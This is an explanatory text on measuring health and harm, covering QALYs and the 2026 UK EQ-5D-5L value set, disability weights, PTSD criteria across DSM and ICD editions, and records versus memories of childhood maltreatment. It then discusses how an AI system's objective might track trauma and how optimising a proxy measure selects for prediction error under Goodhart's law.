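An ordinal scale, such as the stages of hypertension, only puts things in order. Stage 2 is worse than stage 1, but the difference between them need not equal the difference between stage 1 and normal blood pressure. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured. A rise from 120 to 130 mm Hg is the same increase in pressure as a rise from 150 to 160, although it may not add the same amount of risk.

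Answers to health questionnaires are usually ordinal. The EQ-5D, which health economists use for many diseases, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In its newer version, patients choose one of five levels for each of these areas, from 1 for no problems to 5 for the most severe.

To average or add up people's health, we need numbers whose differences show how much better one state of health is than another. Suppose two care homes have two residents each. Both residents of the first home have moderate pain (level 3). In the second, one resident has no pain (level 1) and the other has severe pain (level 4). The average is 3 in the first home and 2.5 in the second, so the second seems to be doing better. But the levels only rank pain by severity, so we could just as well label severe pain 10 and extreme pain 11. The second home's average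 would then be 5.5, and the first home would seem to be doing better.

### Quality-adjusted life years

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is an attempt to measure health as a number. We multiply the years a person lives in a state of health by the utility of that state, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, compares a treatment's extra cost with the extra QALYs it provides.

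NICE (2026) describes how to convert a patient's questionnaire answers into a utility. The answers form a profile such as 11231, which means slight problems with usual activities, moderate pain and no other problems. Five questions with five possible answers each give 5⁵ = 3,125 profiles. Researchers interview members of the public to estimate a formula, called a value set, that converts each profile into a utility.

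The usual interview method is time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks someone to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then asks how many years in full health would be just as good. If she answers seven, she would give up three years to avoid the state, and its utility for her is 7/10 = 0.7.

Some people consider the worst health states worse than being dead. For these states, the interviewer can add ten years of full health before the ten years of illness. If a respondent thinks this twenty-year life is as good as six years in full health, the state's utility u satisfies 10 + 10u = 6, so u is −0.4.

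The method assumes that a person's willingness to give up years depends only on how bad the illness is. A woman who wants to see her granddaughter grow up might refuse to give up any years, even to escape severe pain. Her answer would then imply that the pain has no effect on her utility.

Suppose a health service can afford one of two programmes, each for the same number of patients. One relieves chronic pain, which raises a patient's utility from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years, a gain of 10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2 QALYs per patient. The other is a cancer drug that gives each patient three more years of life with the same chronic pain, a gain of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 QALYs. The health service should therefore choose pain relief.

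If we change the utility of chronic pain from 0.6 to 0.7, pain relief gains 10 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 1 QALY and the cancer drug gains 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The choice reverses because a higher utility makes it less valuable to relieve the pain and more valuable to extend the lives of people who have it.

### The new UK value set

A change of this kind happened in England in 2026. Until then, NICE had used values from interviews in the early 1990s, which covered an older version of the EQ-5D with three levels per question. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) had reported values for the five-level version, based on answers from 996 people in England. NICE declined to recommend them because independent reviewers had concerns about the data and the statistical model.

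*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the replacement. The researchers interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 health states and used a statistical model to estimate utilities for the rest. Each person valued ten states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. The researchers discarded answers that participants said they would reconsider.

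Compared with the 1990s values, anxiety, depression and problems with usual activities now reduce utility by relatively more, and problems with mobility and self-care by relatively less. Pain still matters most. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, cautions that some of the difference may come from changes to the questionnaire and the interviews rather than changes in people's preferences.

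The worst state has nearly the same utility in both sets, −0.594 in the old one and −0.567 in the new. Between the extremes, the new utilities are generally higher and closer together. The average across all 243 possible profiles rose from 0.137 to 0.322. The old formula subtracted an extra 0.269 from each of the 211 profiles that included an extreme problem.

*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions. The QALY gains from cancer drugs rose by an average of 12.5%. For non-cancer treatments that improved quality of life without extending life, such as those for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, the gains fell by an average of 37.5% and the cost of each QALY rose by 61.4%.

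NICE acknowledged that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but argued that the new values better reflect what the public now cares about. It confirmed the change on 27 August, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body. NICE had proposed applying the new values only to evaluations that began after the change. Two equally effective migraine drugs could therefore receive different verdicts if their manufacturers applied at different times.

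### Disability-adjusted life years

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures lost health, so a health service aims to reduce the number of DALYs. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* gives the standard calculation, which adds years of life lost to years lived with disability. Years lived with disability are the number of people with a condition multiplied by its disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death.

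Suppose that, in one year, a disease kills ten people who would each have lived another 30 years. It also leaves 1,000 people with a disability whose weight is 0.2. The disease's burden for that year is 10 × 30 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 500 DALYs.

One programme could prevent five of the deaths, which would avoid 150 DALYs. Another could relieve the disability in all 1,000 people for the year, which would avoid 200 DALYs if the disability weight is 0.2, but only 100 if it is 0.1. The weight therefore determines which programme avoids more DALYs.

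### The Global Burden of Disease weights

The most widely used weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* describes how a panel of ten health experts rated 483 health states for the study's 1996 edition. Critics objected to letting so few experts decide, and later editions used ratings from the public.

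The researchers asked people which of two imaginary individuals with different health problems was healthier. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* lists surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania, the United States and four European countries, plus an open online survey.

The researchers used probit regression, a statistical method, to turn these choices into numbers. If respondents split evenly between two states, the method rates the states as equally severe. If 84% say that the first person is healthier, it places the states about one unit apart, and if 98% say so, about two units apart. This gives an interval scale but doesn't establish which points on it represent full health and death. To establish those points, the researchers also asked people to compare the benefits of programmes that prevent deaths and programmes that prevent illness.

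The method assumes that people agree more when the difference between two states is larger. That is often reasonable, but people can also agree about small differences. Nearly everyone would say that someone with two broken fingers is less healthy than someone with one. From that comparison alone, the method would treat the second broken finger as a great loss of health.

Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, compared each survey's results with those of all the surveys combined. The correlation was at least 0.9 everywhere except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. They concluded that people in different cultures broadly share values about losses of health. Other researchers have debated the significance of this finding, according to *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, which used the same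 method in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

Two countries' weights can be highly correlated without being close in value. If every weight in one country were twice the corresponding weight in the other, the correlation would still be perfect. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports that weights from a Japanese survey of 37,318 people correlated highly with the global weights, but 55 of the 226 weights differed by more than a factor of two. A difference of that size was enough to reverse the choice between the two programmes above.

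*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added the European surveys to the earlier data and found that the weights depended on details in the descriptions of health states, though whether the problem was temporary or chronic made almost no difference. The Global Burden of Disease study's more recent weights use answers from over 60,000 people.

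Some countries, including the Netherlands, have continued to produce their own weights. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) surveyed 3,994 people for *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* reports a survey in four European countries that gave slightly lower weights than the 2010 global study for the same descriptions. The paper suggests this is because the two groups of respondents had different preferences.

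### Patients' ratings and the public's

Patients often rate their own condition as less bad than the public does. This may be because they adapt, by learning new ways of doing things or caring about different things. Healthy people may also think too much about what they would lose and forget how much of their life would stay the same. But patients may also use the scale differently. Someone who has been in hospital for months might call a day "good" if she can sit up.

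Patients seem to have the stronger claim to rate a condition, because they know what it is like. But the public pays for a national health service, and anyone might become ill. Patients who have adapted to a bad situation may also give it ratings that make it look less worth changing. NICE requires value sets to use the preferences of a representative sample of the population.

It isn't obvious whether the public's ratings or patients' own would help patients more. Suppose the public gives life in a wheelchair a utility of 0.6, while a woman who uses one gives it 0.9. A cure that lasts ten years is worth 4 QALYs by the public's rating but only 1 by hers. Saving her life for ten years without a cure is worth 6 QALYs by the public's rating and 9 by hers. We can't use the higher figure each time, because saving and curing her would then be worth 9 + 4 = 13 QALYs, although ten years in full health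 are worth only 10.

Disability advocates object that QALYs make it less valuable to save a disabled person's life than a healthy person's. The USC Schaeffer Center (2025), an American health-policy institute, criticised a defence of QALYs for ignoring the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which it says prohibited public payers from using QALYs in their decisions. It recommends Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness instead. Using patients' own ratings would reduce the problem for the woman in the wheelchair, but not for someone in constant pain who gives her own life a utility of 0.4.

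### Hausman on valuing health

Daniel Hausman, who defended an account of health based on how well the body's parts function, thinks that neither patients' preferences nor the public's should determine the value of a health state. In his essay *Valuing health*, he criticises existing measures for assuming, without argument, that this value must depend on preferences or well-being. He distinguishes a health state's public value from its private value, which depends on the activities and goals a person has already chosen. For example, a stiff finger is a disaster for a violinist but a minor nuisance for a lecturer.

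Hausman argues that a health service should consider public value, which takes account of the whole range of important activities and goals. It matters both that people can choose between many kinds of life and that they succeed in the one they choose. In *Valuing Health* (2015), he says that the public value of a health state depends on how much it limits people's activities and how much suffering it causes.

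His criticism applies well to time trade-off interviews, which ask people what they would give up for their own health, because the answers are then used to divide a public budget. OHE points out that people's choices for their own health can differ from their views on how to divide that budget. When asked how a health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents put quality of life before extending it. Yet the new value set, which also comes from the public's preferences, tends to favour drugs that extend life.

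Hausman's proposal still requires someone to decide how much suffering is as bad as being unable to walk. Asking people what they prefer is an obvious way to decide, so the numbers may still depend on preferences. His approach would also count infertility as a loss for a man who never wants children, because it closes off an important option. That is reasonable when planning fertility services, but odd when judging whether infertility has harmed this particular man.

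### Mixed claims and open procedures

Alexandrova would count "this drug improves quality of life" as a mixed claim, which can be objective if researchers follow her rules on openness, disagreement and consultation. The new UK value set does fairly well by this standard. Rowen and colleagues published their method, an independent team checked the data and the model, and patients and members of the public helped shape the study. But the results aren't robust to a change in values. For example, whether a migraine drug is good value for money depends heavily on which value set we use.

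Alexandrova also thinks the usual tests of validity can hide value judgements. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, she complains that researchers mostly check well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, and leave philosophy out. If two questionnaires both ask how satisfied people are with their lives, a high correlation between them can't show that satisfaction is what makes a life go well.

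Critics can object that science doesn't need mixed claims. Instead of claiming that a drug improves health, a researcher could claim that it produces more QALYs than its rival under the 2026 UK values. Anyone can check this without accepting the values. This seems a good way to report results, and it would suit the designers of an AI system, who could state the values they had built in. But a health service that acts on the result has to accept the values too, so someone still has to defend them.

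Open procedures can also produce bad answers. The psychiatrists who classed homosexuality as a disorder could have consulted the public, and much of it would have agreed with them. Alexandrova can reply that the psychiatrists should have included gay people and taken the conflict seriously. That would have improved the discussion, but her rules don't specify how to settle any disagreement that remains.

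### Validity tests for computer systems

Computer systems often assign numbers to things nobody can observe directly, such as a person's risk of committing another crime. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that developers should test these numbers for reliability and validity, as social scientists do with questionnaires. The paper calls what developers want to measure a construct. One algorithm, for example, used the cost of patients' care to measure the construct of medical need.

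*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* applies their framework to language models that evaluate the output of other systems. It describes several types of validity, and we can use four of them to assess a care home's count of incident reports as a measure of harm:

- Content validity: the measure covers every relevant part of the construct. The count fails this test, because it omits loneliness.
- Convergent validity: the measure correlates with other measures of the same construct. We could compare the count with a nurse's own assessments of the residents.
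- Predictive validity: the measure predicts related things that we can observe. Homes with more reported incidents should later send more residents to hospital.
- Hypothesis validity: the measure supports what we already have good reason to believe. If sedatives make people unsteady, there should be more reports about residents who take them.

The count could pass the last three tests and still be a poor measure of harm. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is enough for a given use. A count may be valid enough for deciding where to put handrails but not for deciding whether a resident should leave her chair.

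### Which measures are objective

None of the measures that combine different aspects of health is value-free, but all of them can be procedurally agreed.

| Measure | Value-free | Report-independent | Procedurally agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure in mm Hg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosis of hypertension | No | Yes | Yes, within one guideline |
| EQ-5D answers | Yes, as a description | No | Yes |
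| QALYs | No | No | Yes, with one value set |
| DALYs | No | Partly | Yes, with one set of weights |

A patient's EQ-5D answers are value-free only as a record of what she feels and can do, because choosing those five questions to measure her health is a value judgement. DALYs depend partly on patients' reports. Their weights come from other people's opinions of how bad each condition is, but researchers also have to count how many people have each condition. They can count broken hips from X-rays, but to count cases of depression, somebody has to ask people how they feel.

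## Trauma as event, experience and diagnosis

"Trauma" can mean a terrible event, such as a car crash. It can also mean a person's experience of the event, including how she felt at the time and how she later remembers it, or a lasting mental disorder that follows. The best-known such disorder is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include nightmares, flashbacks, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness to danger. In everyday use, "trauma" has come to cover much more than these cases.

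Suppose a lorry hits a car and nearly kills the two colleagues inside, Dan and Priya. Dan is terrified and sure he is about to die. He sleeps badly for two weeks, then recovers and starts driving again. Priya stays calm, pulls Dan out of the car and calls an ambulance. Two months later, she has nightmares about the crash most nights and refuses to get into a car. A count of people in serious crashes would include them both, a count of people who felt terror would include only Dan, and a count of people diagnosed with a disorder would include only Priya.

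### The event criterion for PTSD

Most psychiatric diagnoses depend mainly on symptoms, but a diagnosis of PTSD also requires some contact with a traumatic event. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) defines which events count in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). PTSD first appeared in the third edition, DSM-III, in 1980. The criteria have changed in every edition since, according to *A Crosswalk Study of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Criteria for PTSD* (North, Surís and colleagues, 2022).

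DSM-III required an event that would cause significant distress in almost anyone. This standard concerned people in general, so Dan's terror and Priya's calm would not have mattered. It covered combat, rape and serious accidents, while the accompanying text excluded ordinary bereavement, business losses and marital conflict. A 1987 revision added that the event had to be outside the range of usual human experience. Taken literally, this wrongly excluded rape and domestic violence, because they are common.

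DSM-IV (1994) dropped the reference to unusual events and set two conditions. The person had to experience, witness or learn about an event that involved death, serious injury or a threat to someone's physical integrity, and had to respond with intense fear, helplessness or horror. Many people who had only heard about an event, such as a relative's sudden death, met the first condition. Priya did not meet the second because she had stayed calm, so she was excluded however bad her nightmares were.

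DSM-5 (2013) removed the condition about fear, so Priya now qualifies. It also added sexual violence to the list of events and tightened the rules for people who were not there. Learning about an event counts only if it happened to a close relative or friend, and a death must have been violent or accidental. A woman whose husband dies suddenly of a heart attack in another city could therefore meet the event criterion in DSM-IV but not in DSM-5. Watching a disaster on television doesn't count unless it is part of the viewer's job, such as a police officer reviewing footage of attacks.

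The WHO's classification, ICD-11, came into effect in 2022. For PTSD, the event or series of events need only be extremely threatening or horrific, which leaves more to the clinician's judgement. The guidance mentions the sudden death of a loved one, so the widow could qualify again. The symptom criteria are narrower. A patient must relive the event as if it were happening now, avoid reminders of it and feel that she is still in danger. Complex PTSD, a separate diagnosis, also requires lasting problems with emotions, self-worth and relationships. *Clinician Assessed Rates of PTSD and Complex PTSD in a Medical-Rehabilitation Sample*, a study of 590 Ukrainian military personnel, used these groups of symptoms and found PTSD in 271 people and complex PTSD in another 127.

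The American Psychiatric Association (APA) is now planning the next DSM. Its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced five papers on the plans in January. The public radio station WBHM reported in *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* that the new manual will be an online "living document" that the APA can update more easily, and that there is no strict timeline. In May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) added that the manual will get a new name. These plans concern the manual as a whole, and the DSM-5 event criterion remains in use. Easier updates would let the APA correct mistakes like the one that excluded Priya sooner, but they could also change the number of people with PTSD more often, as a new cut-off did for high blood pressure.

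### Exposure and the risk of PTSD

Most people go through at least one event of this kind, and most such events don't lead to PTSD. Kessler, Aguilar-Gaxiola and colleagues (2017), in *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys*, analysed interviews with 68,894 adults in 24 countries. The interviewers asked about 29 types of trauma, and 70.4% of respondents reported at least one.

Earlier surveys usually asked only about PTSD from each person's worst trauma, which makes PTSD look more likely than it is after a typical one. The WHO interviewers also asked about a trauma picked at random from each person's list, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent all the traumas respondents had reported. By the DSM-IV criteria, PTSD followed 4.0% of these traumas. Respondents had an average of 3.2 traumas each, so this risk per trauma comes to about 13 episodes of PTSD for every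 100 people.

The risk varied greatly between types of trauma, and so did the time that symptoms lasted:

| Trauma | People who had ever experienced it | Risk of PTSD per trauma | Average duration of symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | 3.2% | 19.0% | 110 months |
| Physical abuse by a partner | 4.5% | 11.7% | 83 months |
| Unexpected death of a loved one | 31.4% | 5.4% | 38 months |
| Life-threatening car accident | 14.0% | 2.6% | 53 months |
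| Natural disaster | 7.4% | 0.3% | 13 months |

A simple count of traumas would treat a rape and a car accident as equal. A better count would weight each event by its risk of PTSD multiplied by how long the PTSD lasts. One rape leads to an average of 0.19 × 110 ≈ 21 months of symptoms and one car accident to 0.026 × 53 ≈ 1.4 months, so a designer could count one rape as about 15 car accidents. But these weights come from what people told interviewers about their symptoms, so the count would no longer be report-independent. The weights also leave out everything bad about rape apart from PTSD.

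The choice of event criterion also affects these figures. Unexpected deaths of loved ones accounted for 22.2% of PTSD episodes in the surveys, more than any other type of trauma. Some of those deaths must have had natural causes, and DSM-5 would exclude many of those natural deaths as traumatic events.

The 4.0% figure is probably too low. The interviewers had no clinical training, and when clinicians re-interviewed some respondents, they found that the survey had identified only 38.3% of the people they diagnosed with PTSD. It had correctly classified 99.1% of the others as not having PTSD. If those rates hold for every trauma, the true risk r satisfies 0.383r + 0.009(1 − r) = 0.04, so r is about 8%. When asked, 4.9% of respondents also said they had been through something they didn't want to talk about, and PTSD followed 9.2% of these private traumas. Official records would probably miss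 many of them.

A figure for one group of crash survivors may not apply to another. *Incidence of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Road Traffic Accident* found that 46.5% of survivors in orthopaedic care in Bahir Dar, Ethiopia, had enough severe symptoms to meet the DSM-IV symptom criteria, compared with 2.6% after car accidents in the WHO surveys. The results are compatible because orthopaedic patients tend to have serious injuries, and the Ethiopian study counted symptoms from a questionnaire, while WHO survey respondents looked back over their whole lives.

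### Agreement between clinicians

If two clinicians assess the same patient, they may disagree about whether she has PTSD. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the two assessors agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance.

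The APA tested some of the DSM-5 diagnoses at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*). The interviews were between 4 hours and 2 weeks apart (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*). The clinicians' agreement on PTSD had a kappa of 0.67, which *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, calls a "historic accomplishment".

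If two clinicians each diagnosed PTSD in 20 of the same 100 patients, they would agree by chance on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of patients. With a kappa of 0.67, they would agree on 0.68 + 0.67 × 0.32 ≈ 89%. Both would diagnose PTSD in about 15 patients, and each would diagnose it in about five more whom the other did not. An AI system that relied on one clinician's diagnosis would therefore often get a different answer if it relied on the other's.

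Agreement was worse for some other common diagnoses. Psychiatric News (2012) reported that the APA's report called the reliability of major depression and generalised anxiety disorder "questionable" but acceptable. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, said this was partly because their symptoms can fluctuate over several weeks, so a patient's condition might really have changed between interviews.

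The result for PTSD may be better than we should expect elsewhere, because the APA assigned each centre diagnoses that its clinicians often treated. The trials also tested only reliability. Both clinicians had little information beyond an interview with the patient, so they could agree on a wrong diagnosis if she gave them both the same misleading account.

Patients with the same diagnosis can also have very different symptoms. DSM-5 lists 20 symptoms of PTSD in four groups. A patient needs at least one of five symptoms of reliving the event, one of two symptoms of avoidance, two of seven changes in mood and thinking, and two of six symptoms of heightened arousal. There are 31, 3, 120 and 57 ways to meet these requirements, so 636,120 combinations of symptoms (31 × 3 × 120 × 57) meet all four.

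Isaac Galatzer-Levy and Richard Bryant published this count in 2013. *Stellate ganglion block treats posttraumatic stress* compares it with 227 combinations for major depression. Two people can both have PTSD without sharing any symptoms. However, *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* points out that counts of symptom combinations are upper bounds, because researchers calculate them from the diagnostic rules rather than from patients. The ICD-11 approach allows far fewer combinations. The six symptoms in the Ukrainian study fall into three groups of two, and a diagnosis requires at least one symptom from each group, so only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations are possible.

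The threshold matters more for an AI objective than the number of combinations. If a treatment reduces one patient's symptoms from six to five, she no longer has PTSD under DSM-5. If it reduces another's from 20 to seven, he may still have it. A system that counted diagnoses would register the first improvement but perhaps not the second, which is much larger.

### Records and memories of maltreatment

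Child abuse and neglect are among the best-studied traumas. Researchers can identify victims prospectively, from records or reports made during childhood, or retrospectively, by asking them later. Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues (2019), in *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment*, combined 16 studies with 25,471 participants and found that agreement between the two methods was low (kappa = 0.19). On average, 52% of people with prospective evidence of maltreatment did not report it retrospectively, and 56% of people who reported it retrospectively had no matching prospective evidence.

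*Why do prospective and retrospective measures of maltreatment differ?* (Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) reviews the possible reasons. Most maltreated children never come to the attention of professionals, and child protection services use stricter definitions than researchers do. Adults remember very little from before the age of three. Some people have reasons to conceal abuse, and a few may invent it. Answers also change over time. One survey asked 7,466 adults about childhood adversity twice, 12 years apart, and 39% gave inconsistent answers.

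Prospective measures are more likely to miss maltreatment in some families than in others. Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Psycho-social factors associated with disagreement between prospective and retrospective measures*, used data on 2,232 twins in England and Wales. Researchers had visited the families four times when the twins were between 5 and 12, and questioned the twins themselves at 18. Twins who reported maltreatment that the visits had missed came from better-off families, with less domestic violence, than those whose maltreatment both methods had identified. An AI system that learned about maltreatment from prospective assessments might therefore overlook it in better-off homes.

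A better interview can improve agreement between evidence gathered during childhood and what people report later. *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited* (Nivison, Filetti and colleagues, 2024) compared evidence that researchers in Minnesota had gathered from birth to age 17 with long interviews about childhood at ages 19 and 26, and found a kappa of 0.56. Agreement also depends on the type of abuse. *Subjective and objective experiences of childhood adversity* (Francis, Tsaligopoulou and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, found that self-reports and more objective measures had a correlation of 0.60 for sexual abuse but only 0.21 for emotional abuse, which leaves more room for interpretation.

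### Danese and Widom's study

If records and memories identify different people, we can ask which better predicts mental disorder. *Personal accounts of childhood maltreatment matter more for mental health* (King's College London, 2020) describes a 2020 study by Andrea Danese and Cathy Spatz Widom that compared the two. They started with 908 people in the American Midwest whom court records from 1967 to 1971 identified as victims of child abuse or neglect. A comparison group of 667 people had no such records but were similar in age, sex, ethnicity and social class. About twenty years later, researchers interviewed 1,196 people from the two groups, at an average age of 28.7, about their mental health and whether they had suffered abuse or neglect as children.

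People with both a court record and a memory of maltreatment had a 35% greater risk of mental disorder than people with neither. Those who reported maltreatment but had no record had a 29% greater risk. Those who had a record but didn't report maltreatment seemed to have no greater risk. The pattern was similar for emotional disorders such as depression and anxiety, which were nearly twice as common among people who recalled maltreatment, with or without a record.

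Court records alone would have been a poor measure of later disorder. They would have grouped victims who remembered the maltreatment, whose risk was higher, with victims who didn't, whose risk was no higher than normal. They would also have missed people without court records whose risk was 29% higher.

Later research supports the finding. Contemporary Pediatrics (2023) reports a follow-up in which people who recalled maltreatment had depression or anxiety at more of the later interviews, while people with only a court record did not. Francis and colleagues combined 17 studies of maltreatment, bullying and dangerous neighbourhoods in a meta-analysis. For maltreatment, the correlation between self-reports and mental disorder was 0.16 after controlling for official records. The correlation between records and disorder was 0.06 after controlling for self-reports, which was consistent with zero.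 Self-reports were the better predictor but still a weak one, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in disorder that remained after controlling for records.

### Objections to the result

These findings don't show that only the experience of maltreatment matters, and not the event itself. The researchers asked people whether they had been maltreated, but not how they had experienced it. Many of those who reported maltreatment without a court record had probably suffered abuse that no court had dealt with. They would have been through both the event and the experience, so we can't tell which of the two raised their risk.

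People with a record but no memory provide better evidence, because courts had established that they were maltreated. They may have stayed well because the courts' intervention led to help. Baldwin and Degli Esposti (2021), in *Triangulating evidence on the role of perceived versus objective experiences*, reply that the same help should also have protected people who had a record and did remember, but their risk was high. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the two groups suffered equally serious maltreatment and received similar help.

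Mental disorder may also affect memory. Someone with depression tends to recall bad events more easily, and a happy person may think of a harsh childhood as normal. In the twin study, among children whom the home visits had identified as maltreated, those who didn't report it at 18 had better mental health and more social support than those who did. Francis and colleagues found that self-reported adversity correlated more strongly with mental disorder measured at the same time (0.15) than with disorder measured later (0.09). This suggests that part of the link comes from disorder affecting memory, but the later correlation would also be weaker if the effects of adversity faded.

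Asking the same person about both her childhood and her symptoms creates a more serious problem, because someone who describes everything in negative terms will report more adversity and more symptoms. When participants reported their own symptoms, the correlation with disorder was 0.15 for self-reported adversity and 0.02 for the objective measures. When a parent or teacher reported the symptoms instead, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.11. Only four studies used other informants, so this reversal is uncertain, but it weakens the claim that events have little effect.

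Another objection is that controlling for self-reports can hide an effect of the abuse itself. Suppose abuse causes depression by leaving a child with painful memories. If we compare only people with the same memories, the abuse will seem to make no difference, even though it caused the memories. Francis and colleagues note that objective measures of adversity do predict disorder in studies that don't control for self-reports. Copeland, Shanahan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Childhood Trauma Exposure With Adult Psychiatric Disorders and Functional Outcomes*, also found that people who had been through more childhood traumas had more mental disorders as adults, even after adjusting for earlier mental health and family hardship.

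Other methods provide some support for the role of perception. Baldwin and Degli Esposti describe a study of twins who grew up in the same neighbourhood. The twin who saw it as more disorderly was more likely to have psychotic experiences. They also compare four studies of physical punishment in different cultures. If perception matters, punishment should be more strongly linked to children's problems where it is less accepted. Two of the studies found this and two did not.

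The evidence suggests that memory and interpretation affect who develops a disorder, and that a record of an event doesn't reliably predict one person's mental health. It doesn't show that preventing abuse would do little good, because a child who is in pain and afraid is worse off at the time, even if she grows up healthy and forgets the abuse.

### Biomarkers

A biomarker is a physical sign that a test can detect, such as a hormone level in the blood or a pattern in a brain scan. The DSM-5 criteria for PTSD don't include one, though a reliable biomarker of trauma would be useful to an AI designer because nobody would have to ask the patient anything.

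The APA is considering biomarkers for the next DSM, and one of its five papers in *The Future of DSM* is about them (Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues, 2026). Psychiatric Times (2026) lists candidates including biological subtypes of psychosis, signs of inflammation and brain-scan patterns in depression, and scores that estimate inherited risk. None of these specifically indicates that a person has experienced a traumatic event.

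Priya's genes might make her more likely than Dan to develop PTSD, but she would have had the same genes without the crash, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the crash harmed her. A difference in her brain might be a result of the crash, or it might have made her vulnerable beforehand. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test people before a trauma as well as after it.

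Even a fairly accurate test would make many mistakes. Suppose a blood test identifies 80% of people who will develop PTSD and clears 80% of those who won't. If 2.6% of people develop PTSD after a car accident, then out of 1,000 people in accidents, the test correctly identifies 21 and wrongly flags 195. Only about one in ten positive results is right. Researchers would also have to check the test against clinicians' diagnoses, which depend on what patients report. The test might then spare later patients from answering questions, but its accuracy would still depend on earlier patients' answers.

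### Options for an AI objective

Suppose the company whose lorry hit Dan and Priya uses an AI system to plan its routes and drivers' shifts, and wants the system to prevent trauma. The system could track events, people's experiences of them, or diagnoses.

Serious crashes are the easiest to track. Police and hospitals record most of them, and the company can publish a rule for which ones count. The system can also help prevent them by acting on causes such as tired drivers and dangerous roads before anyone has symptoms. But a count of crashes doesn't distinguish Dan from Priya. Counting events also works much better for lorries than for families, where abuse often leaves no record and officials scrutinise some homes more than others.

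To track experience, the company would have to ask people about it. The answers would capture Dan's terror, which was bad for him even though he recovered. They would miss people who can't answer, such as young children, and people who prefer not to. They could also change with a person's mood or memory. If the company asked only about fear during the crash, Priya would seem to have suffered little harm.

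Diagnoses capture lasting illness, and clinicians agree about PTSD fairly well when they use the same edition of the manual. But diagnoses would miss Dan, along with anyone whose symptoms fall just below the threshold or who never sees a clinician. They also come too late to be much use in planning a route, because DSM-5 requires symptoms to last for more than a month. Diagnoses would be an even worse measure of harm from child abuse, since every victim who stayed mentally healthy would count as unharmed.

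For a system that plans routes, avoiding serious crashes is the best of these targets, because it would benefit both Dan and Priya, whichever of them would have become ill. It would be the wrong target for a system that arranges care after a crash, which would need to know that Priya has nightmares and Dan doesn't. For now, the only practical way to find out is to ask them.

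## What happens when a system optimises a measure of harm or health

Once a system chooses its actions based on a count of crashes or injuries, the link between that count and real harm can weaken or even reverse. This is Goodhart's law, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Optimising a measure can fail to produce the best result even without any cheating. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is only partly related to skill, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

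### Selecting for error

Suppose the care home's AI assistant can choose among 1,000 plans for staffing and medication. The true number of injuries a year varies between plans, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. The assistant can't observe this number in advance, so it ranks the plans by predicted injuries. The prediction errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent of the true numbers and both follow normal distributions, the predictions have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5.

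The lowest of 1,000 predictions will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations below average, at 5.5 injuries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the share of such an improvement that is real. This share is the variance of the true numbers divided by the total variance, or 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2. The plan with the lowest prediction seems to prevent 14.5 injuries, but only 2.9 of these are real and the other 11.6 are error, so the home should expect about 17 injuries.

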